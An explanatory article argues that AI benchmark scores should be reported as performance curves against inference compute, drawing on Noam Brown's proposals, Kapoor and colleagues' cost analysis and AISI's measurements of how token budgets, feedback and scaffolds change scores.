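# Reporting AI benchmark scores as curves against inference compute

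## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. They customarily report one number per model, usually the percentage of problems it solved. On hard problems, that number now depends a good deal on how much computation the model could use, which most developers leave out of their tables. Some researchers want evaluators to publish a curve instead, showing the score at different amounts of computation. The most persistent of them is Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes a similar recommendation.

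### Compute, budgets and the curve

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses to answer a question or work on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model runs its network again for each token it writes, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computation. The budget is the most that an evaluation allows per attempt. Evaluators set it in tokens, dollars, time or turns (a turn is one exchange between the model and its tools).

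For years, hardly anyone needed to think about inference budgets. Chatbots answered straight away, and a ChatGPT query cost less than a cent, Brown (2026) estimates in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford University lecture. Reasoning models changed this because their developers train them to write out long intermediate working before answering, which uses more tokens. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran seven popular benchmarks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write out such working, produced around 5.5 million, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*.

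Scaffolds extend the range much further. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and may combine many calls to it. With a scaffold, a "run" has no natural size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, warns that "one run" can mean a single response or a tree of dozens of calls. In his Stanford lecture, Brown said that o1 worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and Brown says current scaffolds run for days or weeks.

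To define the curve, fix a model, a scaffold and a benchmark of N problems. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the model solves problem i when it may spend x on it. The expected score at expenditure x is then

s(x) = (1/N) · [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_N(x)]

and the performance curve is the graph of s against x. A benchmark score, as companies usually print it, is one point on that graph, s(x₀), often with no mention of x₀. The plateau is the part of the graph where more compute no longer raises s appreciably.

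How soon the plateau arrives depends on the task. Brown described two extremes in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an episode of the No Priors podcast. Someone who doesn't know Abraham Lincoln's birth date, and can't look it up, will do no better after a week of thought than after five seconds, and much the same is true of a model. But anyone can eventually solve a sudoku by trying random numbers and checking whether they fit. Brown places every benchmark somewhere between the two.

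Where the curve is flat, x₀ hardly matters and one score describes the whole curve. This was roughly true of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Brown guesses that it would have done little better with a budget of $10 million than with $10. So reporting a single number was reasonable when the practice began.

### The case for reporting cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for reporting cost alongside accuracy in *AI Agents That Matter* (July 2024), shortly before reasoning models appeared. Their argument was about agents, which are systems in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.

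A language model's output varies from one call to the next, so repeated attempts can raise its score. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker, such as a suite of software tests, recognises a correct answer. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.1, five attempts succeed 41 percent of the time and twenty attempts 88 percent, although the model itself has not improved. Real attempts are rarely independent and some problems are far harder than others, so measured gains come more slowly, but they can continue over a very large number of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and to over 30 percent with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the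 system's top ten answers was right. They saw "seemingly no limit" to the amount of compute that could keep raising accuracy.

They then tested whether published agents outperformed simple retrying. They used a version of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, that supplies example tests with each problem. They re-ran three well-regarded agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, each of which runs the code it writes and tries to repair or rethink whatever fails, and compared them with some deliberately simple baselines. One baseline called a model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. Another did the same while raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. An "escalation" baseline started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

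The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the rising-temperature baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than that baseline, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced these three agents reported running cost as a headline figure. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, even for researchers who don't care about cost, because simply retrying raises accuracy.

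HumanEval problems are easy by today's standards, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed that the elaborate methods might be worth using on harder ones. The results also depend heavily on the supplied tests. Without a way to recognise a right answer, a system has to use a method such as taking the most common answer among many, which stops improving sooner. In an example from Brown's lecture, majority voting raised the score of Minerva, a mathematical language model, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on a benchmark of competition problems, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats the advice to report accuracy and cost together but rates the evidence behind it as a single re-evaluation study, with nothing strong. That rating seems fair for the claim that simple baselines match complex agents. The narrower claim, that an unstated number of attempts can inflate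 a score, follows almost from arithmetic alone.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted evaluators to plot every system by accuracy and cost, then draw a Pareto frontier joining the systems that no other system beats on both. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later did this across a range of agent benchmarks and found that, on average, fewer than a third of the models tested lay on the frontier. A performance curve differs from such a frontier because it follows one model from setting to setting, whereas the frontier runs through many systems, each of which may appear at only one setting. Only the performance curve lets a reader work out what would happen if somebody spent ten times as much on the same model.

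### The o1 chart

OpenAI published a curve of this kind on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1. The chart had two panels showing accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. One panel plotted accuracy against training compute, and the other plotted it against test-time compute. Accuracy rose steadily with test-time compute.

The axis needs some care. It was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means

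s(x) ≈ a + b · log x

where a and b are constants. If ten times the compute buys ten percentage points, the next ten points cost ten times as much again, a hundredfold in all. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), complained that the format makes a weak relationship look like healthy progress, since costs have to grow exponentially to keep the line straight. He also pointed out that OpenAI had put no numbers on the horizontal axis. A reader could see that o1 improved with more compute and had no way of telling how much compute any point on the line represented. Nor can the line stay straight for ever, since no score exceeds 100 percent.

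Even so, the chart made it hard to speak of o1 as having a single AIME score. Ord treats it as the start of a trend for such charts. He also asked for the curves of old and new models to cover overlapping ranges of compute, which OpenAI's had not, so that readers can compare the models at the same amount of compute.

### Brown's argument

Brown worked on poker programs before he worked on language models. In 2015 his Carnegie Mellon University group's program, Claudico, lost an 80,000-hand match to four top professionals. Its successor, Libratus, won in 2017, largely because it spent computation on planning while it played. In February 2023, nineteen months before the o1 chart appeared, Brown remarked in a conversation with the AI company Imbue (2023) that the field was scaling up training while the cost of inference stayed fixed. The methods used in poker and Go were specific to those games,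 and he thought that whoever found a truly general way to use extra computation at inference time could get huge gains.

Brown set out his complaint about evaluation publicly in February 2026, during a dispute over the safety reporting for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In posts reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, he wrote that laboratories and safety organisations had to adapt to a world in which "intelligence is a function of inference compute". He argued that evaluators should ask, for example, what score a model would reach if someone spent $1,000 on inference with a really good scaffold.

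Brown (2026) presented the argument on 26 April in an invited talk, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Shortly before the written version came out, he put it more bluntly in an interview with Francois Chaubard, published in transcript by The Transcript Desk as *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. He traced the problem to the discovery that a model does better when simply prompted to reason step by step, which came well before o1. He said that since reasoning models arrived, reporting a single number had become "kind of silly".

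The full statement is an article, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, which Brown posted on X on 8 June 2026. It makes three recommendations:

1. AI laboratories should publish performance curves for their models, or at the least disclose the budget behind each score.
2. Benchmarks should track how much inference compute each entry uses, or fix an explicit budget.
3. Safety frameworks, the company policies that tie safeguards to measured capabilities, should account for inference compute and estimate a model's capability at several budgets.

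The weaker half of the first recommendation is easy to follow, since a laboratory knows what it spent. The second has a working precedent in ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, which already reports scores against cost, a practice Brown praised to Chaubard. For instance, it reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 per task. This is still only one point, but readers can tell where it belongs on the horizontal axis.

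The third recommendation says "estimate" because Brown holds that the best current models can go on improving for weeks on some tasks, so nobody can run every test to its plateau before a release. On *No Priors* he suggested measuring up to an affordable budget and projecting the slope from there, and added that there had been little research on how to do this. He also sees the expensive end of the curve as a preview of what models will later do for less money. In the Stanford lecture he supposed that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a 10,000-fold fall, which is steeper than the measured record supports. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) put the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score at between 9-fold and 900-fold. At the fastest of those rates, the $1 million capability would still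 cost about $1,100 a year later.

When a benchmark cannot produce a whole curve, Brown's fallback is for the evaluator to fix one budget and tell the model what it is. A model that isn't told the budget may still be exploring when it runs out, or may stop early with most of it unused. In either case, the score partly reflects an approach that didn't suit the budget. Fixing the budget makes entries comparable, but the ranking might change at a larger one.

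On *No Priors*, Brown explained why so little has changed. Researchers agree with him in private, he said, but still publish the usual grid of models and single scores because readers expect it, and readers expect it because everyone publishes it. He hoped that an open call would help people change together. Like Kapoor and colleagues, he also worried about gaming. Someone could run a model five times and let a judge pick the best answer, and the result would look like a better model until someone controlled for the compute. A month after the article, he made the same case at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. In the abstract of his talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety.

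Brown works for OpenAI, which sells some of the models that these comparisons rank, and he has said that he wrote the article because GPT-5.5 looked only slightly better than its predecessor on the customary grid. His proposal therefore deserves some suspicion. But his third recommendation would make OpenAI's own safety testing harder and more expensive. *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper from a Princeton group with no model of its own to promote, had called for cost reporting two years earlier. AISI, which doesn't sell models either, based its recommendation on its own experiments, in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens.

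## What does a single score hide when models are compared?

Take two invented models, A and B, and a benchmark that an evaluator runs at three budgets.

| Tokens allowed per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| 100 million | 60% | 70% |

An evaluator who can afford 1 million tokens ranks A first, and one who can afford 100 million ranks B first. At 10 million the models tie. If both scores follow a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and x is the budget in millions of tokens, then

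s_A(x) = 40 + 10 · log₁₀ x

s_B(x) = 30 + 20 · log₁₀ x

Model B needs about 32 million tokens to reach 60 percent, while model A needs 100 million. To reach 40 percent, A needs 1 million tokens and B needs about 3.2 million. Which model is more efficient therefore depends on the target score.

Comparing the same two models by a single score can mislead a reader even if nobody imposes a budget. Suppose B stops on its own after 32 million tokens, while A continues to 100 million. If both score 60 percent, the table shows a tie, although B used about a third as many tokens.

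### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

Brown's real example resembles that last case. One chart in his June article scores each model at its own maximum, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, looks little better than GPT-5.4. Another chart compares the models at equal numbers of tokens, and GPT-5.5 looks much better. However, the two charts come from different cybersecurity evaluations, so part of the contrast may be due to the change of test. Plotting one evaluation both ways would have made the point more clearly.

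The published results do contain small gaps of the kind Brown complained about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 79.0 for its predecessor on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. On OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string, the scores are 88.1 and 83.7. OpenAI ran both models at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the results table doesn't list token counts. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor on three coding benchmarks while using fewer tokens. For one of these, SWE-Bench Pro, the table shows the 0.9-point gain but not the reduction in tokens.

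Outside testers found larger gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular measured an average success rate of 26 percent for GPT-5.5 on a set of long attack scenarios, against 9 percent for GPT-5.4, and that the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its hardest self-contained cyber tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent. The margins on those scores are 16 and 19 points, so their ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 never completed it.

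Brown seems to be right that GPT-5.5 was a bigger step than the launch table suggests, though perhaps only partly for the reason he gives. Irregular's 26 and 9 percent are also single scores, and the gap between them is clear because the test was hard. Scores in the high eighties leave little room for improvement. OpenAI didn't run the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on its professional capture-the-flag set because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it. A harder benchmark can therefore reveal some of what a compute axis would.

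Models that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. AI News reported that GPT-5.5's tokens cost twice as much as GPT-5.4's. OpenAI responded that the new model needs fewer tokens for the same coding tasks, which leaves the effective cost about 20 percent higher. GPT-5.5's lead would therefore look smaller if scores were plotted against dollars instead of tokens. Irregular's figure avoids this problem because it is already in dollars.

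### How far the budget moves a score

We can't tell how common this is from one pair of models from one company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, reports the broadest test so far, covering seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. In the main experiment, the researchers ran six models, three generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. They ran every task five times with oracle feedback, which tells the model whether its answer was right, and five times without. Whenever a model's working grew too long for its memory, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the researchers reused data that AISI had already collected under a similar set-up. The caps ranged from 5 million to 100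 million tokens per attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared each score at the cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically allow. That budget was hard to establish, because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit and 28 omitted the number of answers a model could submit. Two of the benchmarks normally limit time or turns instead of tokens, so they estimated how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where those limits would have applied.

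| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain beyond typical budget (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | about 9 |
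| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | about 0.1 |

Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with a budget increase of only about a third. Per tenfold increase, that is a larger gain than on Humanity's Last Exam and nearly as large as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, scores barely rose even with more than six hundred times the typical budget.

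The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and McFadyen and colleagues report margins of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. Their FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to about one and a half problems. They add that newer models may have seen these problems in training, because the problems came from the public part of the benchmark. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because it is based on 100 questions, but the gain was 15.5 points with the feedback and 8.3 without it.

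A month later, in July 2026, AISI's blog post *More compute, more capability* presented this work to a wider audience. It reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 percent, without specifying whether this meant percentage points or a relative increase. The paper's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are much smaller, but they are measured from higher starting budgets. The blog post's comparison starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the typical range for both benchmarks, while the paper's starts at the top (7.3 million for one and 16 million for the other), where most of the improvement has already happened.

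For TerminalBench, the blog's starting point is probably more realistic. The top of the range corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. In either case, a reported gain from extra compute is as incomplete as a single score unless the starting point is given.

### What changes between generations

A score of 50 percent can come from a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every task half the time. In the notation of the previous section, every pᵢ is either 1 or 0 for the first model, and every pᵢ is 0.5 for the second. Retrying would help the second model a lot and the first not at all. McFadyen and colleagues therefore broke the improvement between model generations into three parts:

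- Reach is the proportion of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Requiring two rules out a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the proportion of attempts that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve those tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues could make this comparison on six of the seven benchmarks, since The Last Ones is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. They were more efficient on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers conclude that recent progress has come mainly from reach and reliability.

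That is a fair summary across benchmarks, though it understates the efficiency gains in cybersecurity. The fitted coefficients for the capture-the-flag tasks imply that the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve a task of average difficulty, and that it needed only about a quarter as many output tokens for the tasks it could solve. Brown took his example from cybersecurity, where the efficiency gains were largest, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at equal tokens may support his argument more strongly than examples from other fields would.

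The curves of different generations also rarely cross like those of the invented models A and B. On average, newer models started to succeed at smaller budgets and finished with higher scores, so their curves tend to lie above the older ones. Comparing the generations at a single budget will therefore usually rank them correctly but give the wrong gap between them.

Whether the gap between models grows with the budget depends on the benchmark. AISI says in the blog that newer models benefit disproportionately from more compute. The paper's measure of this is the slope of each curve after a model begins to succeed. Slopes rose clearly with release date on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but showed little or no relationship with it on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The claim therefore holds for about half the benchmarks, and for most of them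 the evidence comes from six models.

### Measured progress depends on the budget too

A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. AISI compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Tasks that would take humans longer required more tokens. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million.

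AISI describes the relationship between task length and tokens needed as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. It also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The two are not quite consistent, because with an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the rule of thumb suggests nearer a thousand times as many. AISI has not yet published the detailed analysis, and it warns that tasks vary widely around the trend. For now, the claim that longer tasks need more tokens is more believable than the round numbers in the rule of thumb.

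The inference budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI tracks this horizon for cyber tasks at an 80 percent success rate. For today's best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year is also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. If the trend is exponential, that difference would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half. Forecasts of when models will manage week-long attacks would therefore give quite different dates depending on the budget, even for the same models and tasks.

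The 14-hour estimate is somewhat doubtful, however, because it is longer than any task in the suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the longest task takes 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. Few of those six have a measured human time. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. It may have been able to produce the July estimates only because it used a penalised statistical fit, which discourages extreme values.

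The lower figure, a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, is also questionable. AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six of the longest tasks every time within that budget. That is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon unless the best models were failing many shorter tasks. The budget seems to change the measured horizon a lot, but I would not rely on the sevenfold ratio.

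Comparisons with humans can also hide unequal resources. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, by the METR researcher joelbkr and a colleague, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Each problem would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars' worth of work, while a model run costs at most a few dollars. On PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers, the human experts had four times as long as the models. The post predicts that recent models would do much better with comparable resources. It doesn't test this, but METR's experience makes the prediction plausible. Its staff expected scores on one set of research-engineering tasks to level off as they added more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

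### Where extra compute buys little

HealthBench is the clearest counterexample, because all six models' scores levelled off within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and a model giving medical advice can't check its answers this way. McFadyen and colleagues do not rule out other explanations, including that the scaffold was unsuitable or that the automated grader had stopped distinguishing between good answers.

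Some models also plateaued on harder tests. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite. A curve for the whole benchmark hides these regressions, as a single score does, because both average over tasks.

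More thinking can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details that distracted the models. The tasks were designed to find such failures, so the results show that the effect exists but give little evidence of how often it occurs. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) covers more ordinary tasks, including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation. The benefit of extra reasoning varied from task to task and shrank as the problems became more complex, and longer answers were not reliably more accurate.

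Both studies used models that are now old and focused mainly on reasoning length, whereas AISI's agents could often use tools and test their work over millions of tokens. But AISI's study could not have detected the same decline, because McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit once it submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Their curves therefore cannot fall. When they scored the first or last submission instead, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The difference was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it.

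On this evidence, the HealthBench curves are flat enough for a single score to be sufficient. The SWE-Bench Pro curves are nearly flat enough at 16 million tokens, but not at half a million. A single score is also sufficient when the reader already has a fixed budget. A company that will spend two dollars per support ticket only needs to know which model is best at that price.

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens usefully keeps results comparable over several years, but the resulting trend describes progress at that budget and may understate progress at larger ones. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops increasing what a model can do. Evaluators would have to repeat that check as models improve. For example, a FrontierMath budget set at the point where GPT-5's score levelled off would have been too small for its successors.

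## How should a performance curve be measured, drawn and read?

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same benchmark and draw quite different curves. They may measure compute in different units, or one may tell the model when an answer is wrong. Choices like these can change a score more than a new model generation does.

### Tokens, dollars or hours

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Computation per token also varies within a single model. In a long task, an agent rereads its own history at every turn, so evaluators must decide whether to count the tokens it reads or only those it writes. McFadyen and colleagues included input, output and reasoning tokens in their budgets but measured efficiency in output tokens alone.

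The price of a token depends on whether the model writes it or re-reads it from a cache. Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens that Opus 5.5 writes and $0.20 per million that it re-reads (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding software from scratch. At Opus 5.5's prices, a billion tokens would cost $20,000 if the model wrote them all and $200 if they all came from the cache.

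Measuring inference compute in dollars puts large and small models on one axis, in the unit buyers care about. But a price also reflects the provider's hardware, its profit margin and how many requests it processes together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three output prices for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2: $20 per million tokens for batch jobs, $40 normally and $80 in a faster mode. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at a price that was due to double after 30 November, which would shift its dollar curve right by a factor of two with no change in the model. METR adds that the axis should include costs besides inference, such as running an experiment that the agent designs.

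Wall-clock time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but a time axis hides parallel scaling, because ten attempts run side by side take about as long as one while using ten times the compute. Wall-clock time also depends on the provider's speed. Fable 5.2's faster mode, for example, generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

The most useful record is probably the token counts, split into input, cached input and output, with the prices on the day of the test. Readers can then redraw the curve in dollars whenever prices change. They can't recover the token counts from a dollar total.

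### Reading a logarithmic axis

Compute budgets often span a factor of a thousand, so evaluators usually need a logarithmic compute axis, like the one on OpenAI's o1 chart. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Toby Ord, in an essay for Forethought, calls this growth in compute the signature of brute force. He compared the o1 chart with charts from *Large Language Monkeys*, a study that ran models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Those lines also looked fairly straight between about 20 and 80 percent, so a straight line alone doesn't show that a model is doing anything cleverer than retrying. Ord guessed that o1 was doing something cleverer, but OpenAI's chart couldn't confirm or rule that out.

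He also distinguished between kinds of improvement. When a curve moves left, the model reaches the same score with less compute, by a constant factor, which he considered useful but modest. A higher plateau is better because the new model solves problems that the old one couldn't solve with any amount of compute. A steeper slope is also better. If the slope doubles, a gain that used to take 100 times the compute takes only 10 times. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice.

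None of this is visible if the curves don't cover overlapping ranges of compute. OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, against 32 percent for o1, but the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task. Ord estimated that an untrained person would do the same task for $3, and that the model's cost would take about five years to fall a thousandfold. His forecast now looks far too slow, given Gemini 3.1 Pro's result about a year later on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at under a dollar per task. His objection to comparing o1 with o3 still holds, because nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget.

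The scale of the vertical axis can also mislead. METR points out that going from 95 to 100 percent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. It suggests plotting −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This equals 1 at 90 percent, 2 at 99 percent and 3 at 99.9 percent, so a curve that looks flat near the top of an ordinary chart may still be rising on this scale.

### Building a curve from long runs

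The obvious way to measure a curve is to run the whole benchmark again at every budget. AISI's researchers avoid this by running each task with a large cap and working backwards:

1. Run every task several times, up to the cap.
2. For each run i, record κᵢ, the number of tokens used when the run first reached its best score. On a pass-or-fail task, this is the moment of the first correct answer.
3. For any budget t below the cap, credit the run with its score sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and with zero otherwise.
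4. Average over all N runs and plot the result against t.

McFadyen and colleagues write this as

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1[κᵢ ≤ t]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that four of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 1.5, 3 and 8 million tokens, and that the fifth reaches the 10-million cap without success. The curve then stands at 20 percent at 1 million tokens, 40 at 2 million, 60 at 5 million and 80 at 10 million. Separate runs at those four budgets could use up to 18 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million, and every further point on the curve would cost more.

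Reading scores for small budgets off one long run assumes that the run's first million tokens look like a run with a budget of 1 million. In July 2026 METR warned that this holds only if the agent's behaviour depends on the past and not on what it expects. A person with a week to finish a task works differently from one with a day. An agent told it has 10 million tokens might use the first million to read code, while one told it has only 1 million might try a quick fix. The left part of the curve would then understate what the agent can do on a small budget. Ideally, METR would tell both agents and humans their budget and how they will be scored. It says the size of the effect is unclear. A few separate short runs would give a rough estimate of it.

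In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied the limit on answer length from 8 to 1,024 tokens but kept the prompts the same, so the model did not know the limit. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.08 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the lowest limit and 93.18 percent at the highest. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55 percent, and the limit cut off 59 percent of its answers. Much of the curve therefore reflects how long the answers are. Verma recommends publishing the limit with every score, along with the actual answer lengths, the share of answers that hit the limit and the stopping rules.

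Stopping rules also affect how to read AISI's curves. To prevent endless loops, the researchers ended a run when a separate model judged that at least three consecutive submissions were equivalent. Without feedback, 92 to 100 percent of runs ended this way on every main benchmark except TerminalBench. On HealthBench, none of those runs reached the 10-million-token cap. Its curve is flat at the right-hand end because the models had started repeating themselves, not because they used 10 million tokens without improving.

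### Feedback, retries and scaffolds

The same number of tokens can also produce different scores, depending on the protocol. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the models gained by resubmitting after their first answer, with and without oracle feedback. They also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

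| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, oracle feedback (points) | One long attempt | Ten attempts, same total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

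Oracle feedback significantly improved eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that models couldn't work through the options, but the models still needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90 percent of the gain. Someone with a real expert question rarely has anybody to reject the first dozen answers, so the 25-point gain is weak evidence of how much models would improve in ordinary use.

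Feedback is more realistic when something outside the model can check the answer. McFadyen and colleagues give running code and formal proofs as examples. Hacking often qualifies too, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

Splitting the budget across several attempts raises a similar difficulty, because somebody has to recognise the successful one. HealthBench's curve is flat for one long attempt, but ten short attempts raise the score by 28 points, counting a conversation as solved if it scored above the median. A patient with ten pieces of medical advice may not know which one a doctor would prefer. On FrontierMath, ten attempts beat a single long one only when the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newer models did worse with ten, probably because each attempt was too short.

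The scaffold can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules the player must discover, and scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories.

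| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

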